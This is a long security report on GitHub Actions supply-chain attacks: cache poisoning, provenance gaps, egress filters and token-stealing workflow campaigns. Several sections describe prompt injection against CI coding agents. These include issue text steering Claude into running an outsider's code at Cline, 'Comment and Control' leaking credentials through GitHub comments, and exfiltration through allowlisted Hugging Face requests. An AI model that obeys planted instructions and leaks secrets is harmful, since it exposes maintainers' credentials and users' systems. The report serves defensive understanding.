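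A library might depend on 300 packages. Its test job saves those packages as a cache. It also saves a coverage report as an artifact, and a second job posts that report on the pull request. When the maintainers publish a new version, a release job builds the library and uploads it as a release to a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Users then install the release on their own computers.

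GitHub recommends caches for files that rarely change between jobs, and artifacts for results that someone wants after the run, such as a built program or a log. Maintainers sometimes open an artifact, and outsiders often inspect a popular release. Hardly anyone looks inside a cache, because jobs restore it automatically and it should contain only files that the project could download again.

### How a new machine restores a bad cache

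A job finds a cache by its key, a name that the workflow usually computes from the operating system and a fingerprint of the project's dependency list. If the list changes, the key changes, and the job downloads the packages again. But the fingerprint covers only the list, so if someone alters the saved packages and the list stays the same, the job still restores them.

Cache poisoning means saving harmful files, such as altered packages, in a cache that a later job will restore. The later job starts on a new runner with a clean disk, restores the files, and runs them when it builds or tests the project. The attacker's code then has access to that job's token and secrets. Erasing the runner that saved the cache doesn't prevent this, even if that happened hours earlier.

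An agent can cause a milder version of this problem by accident. If it installs the wrong version of a library and the job then saves the folder, the next job may restore that version on its new machine.

GitHub limits the damage by separating caches by branch. According to GitHub, a job looks for a match in its own branch first and then in the default branch. A `pull_request` job saves to a separate area, so a cache that a stranger poisons there can affect later runs of the same pull request but not the project's releases. This separation doesn't contain a cache poisoned on the default branch, because jobs on every other branch fall back on that branch's caches and many release jobs use them directly.

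Until June 2026, many jobs that strangers could start were able to write to the default branch's cache. According to a GitHub post asking users for advice, every workflow run automatically received a credential for the cache, even if the workflow didn't use caching. This included runs started by issue comments and runs in which an agent might act on untrusted input. The credential is separate from the job token, so the permissions in the workflow file didn't affect it. Even if a maintainer restricted a job's token to reading code, the job could still change the files that the release job would run.

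A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but this protects the entry only until GitHub deletes it to free up space.

### Ultralytics: clean source code, altered package

In December 2024, an attacker ran code in a `pull_request_target` workflow at Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, to poison the project's cache. The release workflow later restored that cache and built the first two malicious versions of the library, which mined cryptocurrency on the machines of anyone who installed them.

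Reviewing the source code would not have revealed the attack, because the malicious code entered during the build. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that people discovered the attack when they noticed that the package on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub. Another user complained that the processor was running at 100%. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey et al., 2024) reports that the malicious packages stayed available for more than 12 hours.

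PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that investigators traced the malicious code in the first two versions to the cache. Signed records showed that the project's normal workflow had published those versions, so the code had to come from either the repository or the build. The attacker uploaded the other two versions with the leftover registry token, and these had no such records and matched no activity in the repository.

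PyPI advises maintainers to avoid shared caches when they build and publish releases, and the workflow security checker zizmor warns about release workflows that restore them. Leaving out the cache is probably the simplest defence in this area, because it adds a few minutes to a release job and most projects publish far less often than they test.

### Cline: from a new issue to the release job

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that used Anthropic's Claude as an agent to sort incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that text in an issue's title could get Claude to run an outsider's code.

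The workflow's token could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change code, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). Khan found that the only secret directly exposed was the key for the model. But the workflow ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the job that published a nightly test version of Cline. That job held the tokens for publishing to npm and to two editor extension stores, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX.

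The maintainers had written in the nightly workflow that it should reuse cached packages only if the dependency list "exactly matches". The workflow checked for this, but a matching list doesn't show that the packages are intact.

Cline's production release job didn't use the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly tokens could also publish production versions. Tokens for the two extension stores give access to everything from the same publisher, and on npm Cline used one package for both nightly and production versions. Khan recommended publishing nightly versions under a different name and account, with tokens that work only there.

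Khan demonstrated the first stage in a copy of the repository, using Khan's own model key, and the agent ran the code in every attempt. Khan described what an attacker could do with the cache and the release job, based on Cline's workflow files and experience with the same weakness in other projects. Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

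Someone else had apparently attacked Cline before Khan's article appeared. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reconstructs the intrusion from public archives of GitHub activity. An account unconnected with Khan opened a malicious issue in Cline's real repository on 28 January, 12 days before the article. Bargury concludes that the intruder copied the idea from Khan's test repository, which was public at the time. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in ways that Khan considers signs of a poisoned cache.

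The evidence that the intruder stole the npm token through the cache is strong but circumstantial. Bargury couldn't recover the intruder's scripts, and Khan calls the triage workflow "the most obvious path" but is unsure that the intruder used it. Cline describes the cache route as one an attacker could have used.

On 17 February someone used Cline's npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program. The only change was an extra installation step that put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. By then, users had downloaded the altered version roughly 4,000 times, according to a StepSecurity count reported in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

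Cline describes the payload as benign and says its editor extensions were not affected. Bargury disputes the low severity rating in Cline's advisory. The damage seems to have been small, but whoever held the token could have sent those users almost anything.

### The token Cline thought it had revoked

Cline began rotating its credentials on 9 February and replaced those for the two extension stores, but it deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked on 17 February. After the deletion, Cline checked npm's token page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens, but that page didn't show the exposed one.

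Cline also had a warning before the release on 17 February. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every old publishing token and had found no unauthorised releases. After the release, Cline told Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully.

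If the intruder took the token from a nightly job around the start of February, the token still worked for about two weeks after that job's runner was gone. Testing whether the old token still worked would have been a better check than looking for it in a list.

Cline removed caching from the workflows that hold release credentials. It also set up npm publishing through OpenID Connect, so a release no longer needs a stored npm token.

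### GitHub's cache change of June 2026

On 26 June 2026, GitHub closed the route that attackers had used at Ultralytics and probably at Cline. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job can read the cache but can't write to it if the workflow runs in the default branch's context and someone who isn't a collaborator on the repository can trigger the event.

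| Event that starts the workflow | Access to the default branch's cache |
|---|---|
| `push`, `schedule`, `workflow_dispatch`, `repository_dispatch`, `delete`, `registry_package`, `page_build` | Read and write |
| `pull_request_target`, `issue_comment`, `workflow_run` after a fork's pull request, and other events that outsiders can trigger in this context | Read only |
| `pull_request`, `release` | Read only, but these jobs can write to a separate cache |

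The events in the first row include pushes of new code, scheduled runs, manual starts and requests from other programs. A job that loses write access to the cache logs a warning and continues without saving. Projects that relied on such a job to fill the cache need another workflow to do it, such as one that runs after each push.

The change applies automatically, so it also covers the many maintainers who didn't know about the problem. It would have prevented the triage job at Cline from poisoning the nightly job's cache, since any user can open an issue. But it would not have protected the model key or stopped the agent from running the outsider's code.

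GitHub's rule is based on the assumption that a job is trustworthy if only trusted people or systems can start it. This is usually reasonable for ordinary scripts, because code on the default branch has normally passed the maintainers' review. It is less reasonable for agents. For example, if a project runs an agent every night to summarise the day's new issues, the event is `schedule`, so the job can write to the default branch's cache even though the agent reads text from strangers. The same applies if a maintainer manually starts an agent to review a stranger's pull request.

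The rule also doesn't protect against an attacker who has stolen a credential with write access to the repository. That attacker can push code or start a workflow directly, and the resulting job can write to the cache.

Maintainers can now restrict the nightly agent's cache access themselves. GitHub has released the `cache-mode` setting from its proposal, which can be set to write, read or none for a whole workflow or an individual job. An agent that summarises issues does not need to save packages, so its maintainer can turn off cache access without losing anything. Unlike the June change, this setting protects only projects whose maintainers know to use it.

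Read access also carries a small risk. GitHub warns that anyone who can read a repository can open a pull request, including from a fork, and see the contents of the repository's caches. A job that caches a configuration file containing a password may therefore reveal the password to strangers, even if they cannot alter the cache.

### Artifacts from a stranger's job

The cache rules don't cover artifacts. In the coverage example, the test job runs a stranger's code, so the stranger can control the report that the job saves. The follow-up job, which has a token that can write to the repository, then reads that report.

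Passing an artifact to a follow-up job is safe if that job checks that the artifact is a percentage and then posts it. It is dangerous if the job runs a program from the artifact or lets the artifact's files overwrite its own, because the project is then running a stranger's code with its own credentials, even though the two jobs ran on separate machines. If the follow-up job contains an agent, even a plain text report can be a problem, because the agent may follow instructions in it.

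A release job can build a program from reviewed source code or publish an artifact that an earlier job built. Reusing the artifact saves time and ensures that users get the same file that the project tested. But the release is then only as trustworthy as the earlier job, because any agent or outside code that ran in that job could have altered the file.

### What a provenance attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source and workflow produced a file. A release job on GitHub can use its identity token to get a signature from Sigstore, a public signing service. The attestation identifies the repository, workflow and branch, and users can check it before they install the package.

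Trusted publishing lets a registry accept the same identity token in place of a stored registry token. The maintainer tells npm or PyPI which repository and workflow to trust, much as the owner of a cloud account does.

The compromise of Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about six million installations a week, shows what attestations are useful for. On 26 August 2025 attackers exploited a workflow that checked pull request titles. They obtained a job token with write access, used it to run an altered version of the publishing workflow, and stole the project's npm token. They then published malicious packages that searched users' computers for sensitive data and uploaded it to public GitHub repositories.

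The attackers used the stolen token to publish from outside the project's pipeline, so their packages had no attestations. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* explains that the Nx team could tell from this that the packages hadn't come from its CI. But npm also installs packages without attestations, and the malicious versions stayed available for four hours. The altered version of Cline also lacked provenance. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* notes that the company's scanner flagged this and a change of publisher account, but npm had already accepted the release.

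A missing attestation is therefore useful evidence, but it protects users only if their tools check for attestations and refuse packages without them. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI wrote that such attacks would become less effective once installation tools could check packages against their expected provenance.

Nx moved all its packages to trusted publishing within 24 hours, according to Socket. npm had launched the feature less than four weeks earlier. Nx also began requiring a person to approve each release with two-factor authentication.

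### Malicious releases with valid provenance

A package can have an accurate, signed attestation and still be harmful if malicious code gets into the legitimate build workflow. This happened with the first two malicious versions of Ultralytics in 2024. A larger case followed on 11 May 2026 at TanStack, which makes popular JavaScript libraries.

TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes an attack through a workflow that measured the library's size. The workflow used `pull_request_target` and built code from a stranger's pull request. The workflow's author had seen the danger and put the build in a separate job with read-only permissions, but those permissions didn't restrict the cache. The job saved a poisoned cache at 11:29 UTC. Two minutes later, the attacker removed the changes from the pull request and closed it.

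The cache remained for nearly eight hours until a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow on a new runner. The workflow restored the cache, and the malicious code in it obtained the job's identity token and used it to publish to npm. A second merge started another release job, which restored the same cache. Within six minutes the attacker had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

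Neither release job reached its normal publishing step, because the tests had failed. The malicious code uploaded the packages itself, and npm accepted them because the token was genuine. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the public advisory, confirms that nobody had modified the publishing workflow. TanStack had no stored npm token to steal, but it concluded that once a project sets up trusted publishing, any code that runs in the workflow can obtain permission to publish.

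Unit 42 describes these as the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. SLSA is a set of security standards for building software, and SLSA (2026) analyzes the attack. The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a user who had checked all three would still have installed the malware.

The SLSA project argues that the build system was at fault, not the attestations. npm's built-in provenance meets SLSA level 2, which requires a hosted build system and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires isolation, meaning that one build cannot poison a cache that another build uses, influence a later build's environment in other ways, or reach the key that signs the provenance. Some reports wrongly said that the TanStack packages met level 3.

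This defence is fair, but it doesn't much help users who see a valid attestation and assume the build was isolated. Level 3 also has limits. SLSA acknowledges that isolation doesn't show whether the source code or build instructions were written with good intentions. On GitHub, projects can currently work towards level 3 by using a shared workflow that someone else maintains, but they then have to trust whoever controls it.

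BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) describes a second case three weeks later. On 1 June, attackers published more than 30 malicious npm packages under a Red Hat name. They used a maintainer's compromised account to create temporary branches with a counterfeit release workflow, and did not have to change the protected main branch. npm's trusted publishing accepted the packages, which had valid provenance.

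Preventing the two attacks requires different checks. A rule that accepted releases only from the main branch should have rejected the Red Hat packages. The TanStack packages came from the correct branch, but GitHub's June change would probably have prevented that attack by making the size-measuring job's cache access read-only. The change came about six weeks after the TanStack attack, and it would not have stopped the Red Hat attackers, who didn't need the cache.

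### Checking the release itself

Since an attestation can't show that a build wasn't tampered with, projects need another check before or after they publish, such as Nx's manual approval. This prevents a release job from publishing unnoticed, but the approver has to know what is in the release. If they look only at the source code, they could approve a package like the first malicious versions of Ultralytics.

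Projects can also watch for releases that don't match what the workflow did. Both TanStack release jobs failed, yet packages appeared on npm while the jobs were running. SLSA estimates that an alert for this mismatch would have detected the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about 20 minutes after the first packages appeared. It considers itself lucky that the malicious code broke the tests, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours.

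A stronger check is to have someone else build the package from the same source on separate machines and compare the results. A poisoned cache in the original project wouldn't affect the second build, so the two packages would differ. This works well only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical file. The comparison also can't detect malicious code that is already in the source.

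npm has meanwhile limited what a thief can do with a stored token. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that tokens configured to skip two-factor authentication can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change a package's trusted publishing settings. Publishing a package is not on the list of restricted actions, so a project that moves to trusted publishing still needs to revoke its old tokens.

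One project's release is often an input to another project's build. The malware in the TanStack packages ran as soon as someone installed them. It collected credentials, looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. SLSA counted more than 170 affected packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also a victim, although the security firm Mandiant found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with its production code.

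A CI job that installed one of these packages would have run the malware even with a new runner, an empty cache and an unchanged workflow file, because the package came from a registry that developers had good reason to trust.

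## Outbound network access and what blocking it leaves open

Malware that arrives in a package needs egress, network traffic that leaves the runner, to send anything back to its author. As long as a job can connect to any address, nothing guarantees premise 1, that whatever an intruder obtains stays on the machine.

Restricting egress matters even more for data than for credentials, because a company can replace a leaked cloud key within the hour but can't recall a copy of its private source code or its customers' names. It has to keep that data off the runner or stop it from leaving.

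### Why builds need the internet

By default, a job on a GitHub-hosted runner can connect to any site on the public internet. GitHub acknowledged in its March 2026 roadmap that, as a result, intruders can easily send data out, jobs can download packages from any registry, and owners can't clearly tell expected traffic from unexpected traffic.

Cutting the runner off from the network completely would break most jobs. Suppose a company uses an agent to review changes to a private Python library. The job downloads packages from PyPI, sends the code under review to the model provider, whose servers run the model, and communicates with GitHub throughout.

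GitHub publishes a list of the addresses that a self-hosted runner may need to receive jobs, download actions, obtain identity tokens, and upload logs, artifacts and caches. One entry is a wildcard for Microsoft's cloud storage, which covers much more than GitHub's own files. A runner may stop working if its owner blocks a required address. GitHub's *Better diagnostics for VNET injected runners and required self-hosted runner upgrades* (2025) describes a tool that shows which required connection is failing on a privately networked runner. Previously, owners got only a generic error.

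The usual compromise is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. For the review job, it would contain PyPI, the model provider and GitHub. A fixed build script contacts mostly the same addresses every time, so its list can stay short. An agent might also need to read a library's documentation or look up an error message, so its maintainer has to allow more sites or accept that the agent will sometimes get stuck.

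### Filters inside the runner

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, runs behind a firewall by default. The default allowlist is broad and includes package registries for 12 programming languages, Linux package repositories and container registries such as Docker Hub.

GitHub says the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover the steps that prepare the machine beforehand, or MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall, which "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution".

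Repository administrators can switch the firewall off unless their organisation prevents it. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that an organisation could set the firewall and its allowlist for all its repositories. By default, repository administrators still control these settings.

Other agents and ordinary build jobs need a different filter. One is Harden-Runner, from StepSecurity, the company that discovered the tj-actions attack. Maintainers typically add it as the first step of a job. In audit mode it records outbound connections, and in block mode it stops any that are not on the allowlist. Block mode worked only on Linux until July, when StepSecurity announced support for macOS and Windows on its blog (Kurmi, 2026, *Harden-Runner Block Mode Now Available for macOS and Windows GitHub-Hosted Runners*). Jobs on those two systems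 often hold the certificates companies use to sign their apps, which a thief could use to make malware look legitimate.

A network filter inside the runner is on the same machine as the code it is meant to restrict, so a job with root access can in principle turn it off. Removing administrator rights before the agent starts, as OpenAI's Codex action does, makes this harder, but an earlier step in the same job may have had those rights.

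### Filters outside the runner

An intruder who controls the runner can't switch off a network filter that runs outside it. Companies can get such a filter by placing GitHub's hosted runners in their own private network on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Their existing firewall rules then apply to the runners automatically, and GitHub says they can also monitor the network logs. GitHub made this option generally available in April 2024 for customers on its Team and Enterprise Cloud plans.

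Volunteer projects on GitHub's free plan can't use this option, and it requires setting up and maintaining an Azure network. GitHub also describes cheaper ways to connect a hosted runner to a private service, such as an encrypted WireGuard tunnel, but a tunnel doesn't by itself limit where else the job can connect.

Private networking can also increase the risk. Companies often adopt it so that jobs can use internal databases or package registries, and an agent that follows a stranger's instructions may then be able to reach those systems too. Microsoft's *Designing GitHub Actions Runners on Private AKS* similarly describes a self-hosted runner as "part of the security boundary" because it can access private systems. The firewall therefore needs rules for internal destinations as well as the internet.

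In March 2026 GitHub announced its own firewall for hosted runners, which would not require a private network. It would run outside the virtual machine, and GitHub says it would keep working even if an attacker gained full control of the machine. It would filter at the application layer, so an organisation could set rules not just for IP addresses but also for which domains a job may contact, which types of request it may make and which encryption it must use.

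GitHub plans two modes for outbound network access. The monitor mode would record every outbound request along with the workflow run, job, step and command that made it. The enforce mode would block any request the organisation had not explicitly permitted. GitHub suggests monitoring first, using the results to write an allowlist, and then enforcing it.

GitHub aimed to begin a public preview six to nine months after the announcement, between late September and late December 2026. As of early December, the preview does not appear to have begun, with a few weeks left. GitHub offers a firewall in Agentic Workflows, a separate tool for building agent jobs. That tool became generally available on 28 October, as Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.

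| Filter | Where it sits | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot agent firewall | Inside the runner | Programs the agent starts through its command-line tool | Available, on by default |
| Harden-Runner | Inside the runner | Outbound connections in jobs that include it | Available from StepSecurity |
| Azure private networking | The owner's cloud network | Hosted runners placed in that network | Available on Team and Enterprise Cloud plans |
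| GitHub's egress firewall | Outside the virtual machine | Outbound traffic from hosted runners | Announced, with no sign of a preview |

### Screening packages on the way in

GitHub's package firewall, a different product with a similar name, has been in public preview since 20 October 2026. It checks what a job downloads and doesn't control what the job sends out. The firewall sits between the package registry and a machine such as a runner or a computer running a coding agent. It can block packages that GitHub's advisory database lists as malicious or vulnerable, block new versions for a set cooldown period after release, and check whether a package has lost attestations it used to have.

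The attestation check could have caught the malicious Nx packages, which had no attestations, but not the malicious TanStack packages, whose attestations were valid. A one-day cooldown would probably have stopped both attacks, because people discovered them within hours. Cooldowns work less well if everyone uses them, since malware that can only be detected when it runs may then take longer to find. They also delay urgent security fixes, unless someone grants an exception.

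The preview is limited to npm packages and to customers of GitHub Enterprise Cloud. It also protects only machines configured to send their package requests through it (GitHub, 2026). If an agent's job can still connect to npm directly, a tool with different settings may skip the check. An egress filter could close this gap by blocking direct connections to npm and allowing connections only to the package firewall.

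### What filters stop and what they record

An allowlist is most effective against malware that sends stolen data to the attacker's own server. The connection fails unless the maintainers have permitted that server. This also protects against malware nobody has identified yet, because the filter doesn't need to recognise the malicious code.

Kurmi cites two campaigns that depended on such a connection. Megalodon took secrets from 5,500 public repositories, and GhostAction stole more than 3,000 secrets through malicious workflows. StepSecurity has a commercial interest in this argument, but McCarthy and Ramati also report that GhostAction sent secrets to an outside address. A filter that maintainers add to their own workflows doesn't automatically protect a workflow that an attacker adds. To stop a campaign like GhostAction, the filter has to apply to every job in the repository or organisation,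 as a network-level firewall can.

Filters can also prevent harm when no attacker is involved. An agent diagnosing a failed test might upload a log containing customer data to a public text-sharing site. A filter would block the upload unless the site was on the allowlist.

A network filter can produce evidence that outlasts the runner, even if it blocks nothing. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. A maintainer may learn from the warning that the agent needs another package source, or that something in an issue has misled the agent. GitHub's planned monitor mode would also record permitted requests, which would help investigators who can no longer examine the machine.

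A record of outbound connections is most useful when the destination is unusual. Someone should investigate if the review job contacts an unknown server, but 200 connections to GitHub may just mean the review was long.

### Permitted sites as a way out

A rule that permits a site usually permits every use of that site, including ones the maintainers didn't intend. For example, the tool that Anthropic's Claude Code uses to fetch web pages had blanket approval for Hugging Face, a site where people share machine-learning models. Anyone can publish there, so the approval also covered pages that an attacker controlled. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an attacker who got the agent to read their text could have used requests to those pages to extract files and other data.

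The agent fetched web pages without asking the user, even when the user had restricted its tools. It could also send information out without upload permission, because a page request can itself carry information to the site. Blocking uploads while allowing downloads therefore protects less than it seems to.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, and according to GitLab's advisory database, users with automatic updates had already received the fix. A workflow that pins an older version would still have the flaw. A network filter that blocked Hugging Face would also have stopped the attack, but many machine-learning projects download their models from there.

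Narrower rules help. Copilot's allowlist accepts either a whole domain or a specific path on a site, so a maintainer can permit one project's files without permitting everyone else's. Such rules are harder to write for a service that the job uses in many ways, especially the CI platform itself.

Jobs can't run without GitHub, and Copilot's firewall always allows the agent to communicate with it. But GitHub is also a publishing site, so a job on a public repository can disclose a secret in a comment, commit or workflow log without contacting any other site. The altered tj-actions action and the Nx malware both exposed data on GitHub. The Gheist campaign collected secrets through GitHub's API, so there was no outside server for a filter to block.

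A firewall can identify a request's destination and perhaps its type, but it cannot determine whether the content should be sent. A review comment that quotes a password goes to the same address, in the same type of request, as one that quotes a line of code. Scanning the text for known credential formats can catch some leaks, but it is less useful for private source code, because code reviews normally contain source code.

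The agent has to send the model provider whatever it reads, which may include a configuration file with customer details. The company may have a contract that covers such data, in which case sending it isn't a leak. But the firewall can't distinguish files the contract covers from files it doesn't, so the company has to decide in advance what the agent may read.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that agents from three companies could disclose credentials through GitHub. Guan named the attack Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that text in pull requests, issues and comments could take control of the agents. The workflow started automatically for the Anthropic and Google agents, but someone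 first had to assign the issue to Copilot.

| Agent | What the researchers obtained | Company's response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Credentials, shown in a review finding or the log | Rated the issue critical and blocked one tool | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | A complete API key | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt | $1,337 |
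| GitHub's Copilot agent | Credentials, despite the network firewall | Called it a known architectural limitation | $500 |

The Copilot result is the most relevant to egress filtering because that agent was already behind a firewall. The firewall could block connections to unknown servers, but it had to allow access to GitHub, and the credentials left through GitHub.

Guan thinks the fixes were too narrow. Google changed the agent's instructions but left it with the same tools. Anthropic blocked one tool instead of giving the agent only the tools it needed for a security review. Guan expects a modified attack to work against Anthropic's agent but did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

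None of the companies issued a public advisory or a CVE, the catalogue number that security tools use to track a known flaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Users of older versions therefore had no official warning, and a CI workflow can keep using the same version of an action for years.

Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes a further safeguard, which removes hidden text from user input before the agent receives it. This gives maintainers a better chance of noticing a malicious instruction before they assign an issue. It doesn't stop an agent from following a visible instruction.

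Microsoft's threat intelligence team found a related flaw in another Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands and could remove credentials from its environment, but the tool that reads files lacked the same protection. In a lab test, the agent used the file-reading tool to obtain the model's API key. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking access to the system files involved.

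Microsoft says the key could then have left the job through a request to an outside website, an issue comment, or the workflow log, depending on the workflow's settings. An egress filter could have blocked the request to the website, but the comment and the log would have gone to GitHub.

Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", under which a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. It counts GitHub tools as external communication, so a firewall that allows an agent to post comments doesn't satisfy the rule. A read-only job token can stop the agent from posting comments with that token, but the job still sends its log to GitHub.

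## Changes to the workflow files that later jobs run

Premise 3 also covers instructions. Unlike a poisoned cache, which changes the files a job uses, a changed workflow file changes what the job does. If someone adds a malicious step to a workflow on Monday, a new runner with a clean disk will still execute that step on Tuesday, with whatever secrets the workflow names. This happens in every job until someone removes the step.

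Write access to a repository is therefore more useful to an attacker than access to any one runner. An attacker who can push a workflow can get a new machine whenever they like, and the change doesn't have to reach the main branch. By default, a run follows the workflow file in the commit that triggered it, and everyone with write access can trigger one (GitHub, 2026). Requiring two people to review every change to the main branch doesn't stop an attacker from running a workflow on another branch. The attackers who published the malicious Red Hat packages in June took advantage of this, and three much larger campaigns followed in the autumn.

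### Gheist

The Gheist campaign, which Wiz began tracking in September, used stolen GitHub tokens to add a workflow to every repository each token could reach. The workflow was set to start when it was added. When it ran, it disclosed the repository's secrets to the operators, who then deleted the record of the run. McCarthy and Ramati recovered more than 13,500 branches that the campaign left, from more than 850 compromised accounts. The repositories ranged from personal projects to the private code of large companies. The branch count measures attempts, and many of the planted workflows never ran.

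Some owners had stored their most sensitive secrets in a deployment environment, such as production, and the attackers targeted those too. Owners can require a reviewer to approve a job before it receives an environment's secrets, which would at least have slowed the theft.

In some companies, the operators used the tokens of several users and automation accounts within minutes, and copied private repositories before planting the workflow. Hours later, someone used cloud credentials from one of these companies to look through its secrets on AWS. By 24 October, about two thirds of the accounts were no longer available on GitHub. McCarthy and Ramati think this was probably because they had reported the activity to GitHub.

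### wfx-loot

The second campaign, which the security company Aikido named wfx-loot after labels the attackers used, began on 10 November. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts, which opened harmless-looking pull requests in 61,764 repositories to find out where they had write access. Headlines about tens of thousands of repositories refer to these probes. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that Aikido found at least 1,835 repositories where the credential stealer ran, about 3% of those probed. The true number may be higher, because the malware had settings for private repositories, which outside researchers can't see.

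StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* explains that the attackers used valid tokens to open pull requests and push commits as a developer would, rather than exploiting a bug in GitHub Actions. GitHub had issued some of these tokens to an app from the hosting company Fly.io so that the app could act for users who had connected their accounts. StepSecurity traced 173 of the probes, from 19 accounts, to that app, but it doesn't know how the attackers got the tokens and found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io. Agents often connect to GitHub through apps too, so an owner who reviews only the people with write access can miss other credentials that have it.

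The attackers hid the stealer in existing workflows, in new workflows on temporary branches, in package installation steps and in scripts that workflows already ran. They then reversed the change and removed most of the evidence, usually within a minute, so the next job started from clean inputs. They didn't need a lasting change because they had already stolen the credentials during one job.

Zorz reports that the malware altered settings in victims' AWS and Azure accounts so that the attackers could get back in even after the owners had replaced every secret. Owners have to find and undo each of these changes separately.

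The campaign also shows a limit of blocking known bad addresses. The first copies of the malware sent stolen data to the attackers' own servers, but on the morning of 12 November, StepSecurity found that new copies used the messaging service Telegram instead, so blocking the published addresses no longer worked. An allowlist without Telegram would still have worked, and most projects could leave Telegram off theirs.

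A few infected repositories automatically published new versions of their packages, which spread the malware to a PHP package and a Go module. In the Go module, the malware was only in a workflow file, which Go never runs when it builds the module. Aikido thinks the attackers mainly wanted CI secrets.

### The October campaign

In October the security company Socket reported that more than 500 accounts had added credential-stealing workflows to tens of thousands of repositories. The report describes a third campaign, GhostAction, which first became known in September 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). McCarthy and Ramati consider Gheist distinct from GhostAction because the two use different workflow files and GhostAction sends the secrets it steals to an outside address. Aikido thinks different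 people are probably behind GhostAction and wfx-loot.

| Campaign | Accounts | Repositories or branches | What the second number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, reported September 2025 | 327 | 817 repositories | Repositories affected, with 3,325 secrets stolen |
| GhostAction, 31 August to 30 September 2026 | 373 | 772 public repositories | Repositories that received the workflow |
| GhostAction, 7 to 9 October 2026 | More than 500 | Tens of thousands of repositories | Repositories that received the workflow |
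| Gheist, from 15 September 2026 | More than 850 | More than 13,500 branches | Branches the campaign left behind |
| wfx-loot, from 10 November 2026 | 4,837 | 61,764 repositories | Repositories probed, of which at least 1,835 ran the stealer |

The numbers aren't comparable, because only the first and last rows show how often an attack succeeded, but they show how quickly one token can affect many projects. One evening in October, the GhostAction attackers used a single maintainer's account to push their workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes.

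Accounts hit by GhostAction in October were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot in November, though the attackers may have been different. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attackers put their malware into workflow files that the GhostAction attackers had planted. Those files had apparently been in the repositories for weeks, even though every runner that executed them was new.

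### The approval hold

An earlier campaign, Megalodon, pushed more than 5,700 malicious commits within six hours on 18 May 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Impacts More Than 5,500 GitHub Repositories* (2026). No maintainer could have reviewed them in time. On 28 July, GitHub (2026) began holding workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious until a collaborator with write access approves them in an authenticated web session. A thief who has only an access token therefore shouldn't be able to approve their own run. GitHub applies the hold automatically, so it also protects maintainers who don't know about it.

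The hold stopped Gheist in public repositories. Every public run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval, and the malicious code had never run. However, the hold doesn't cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies operate themselves. There, Gheist's workflows ran to completion. This gap matters because companies often keep their production credentials in private repositories.

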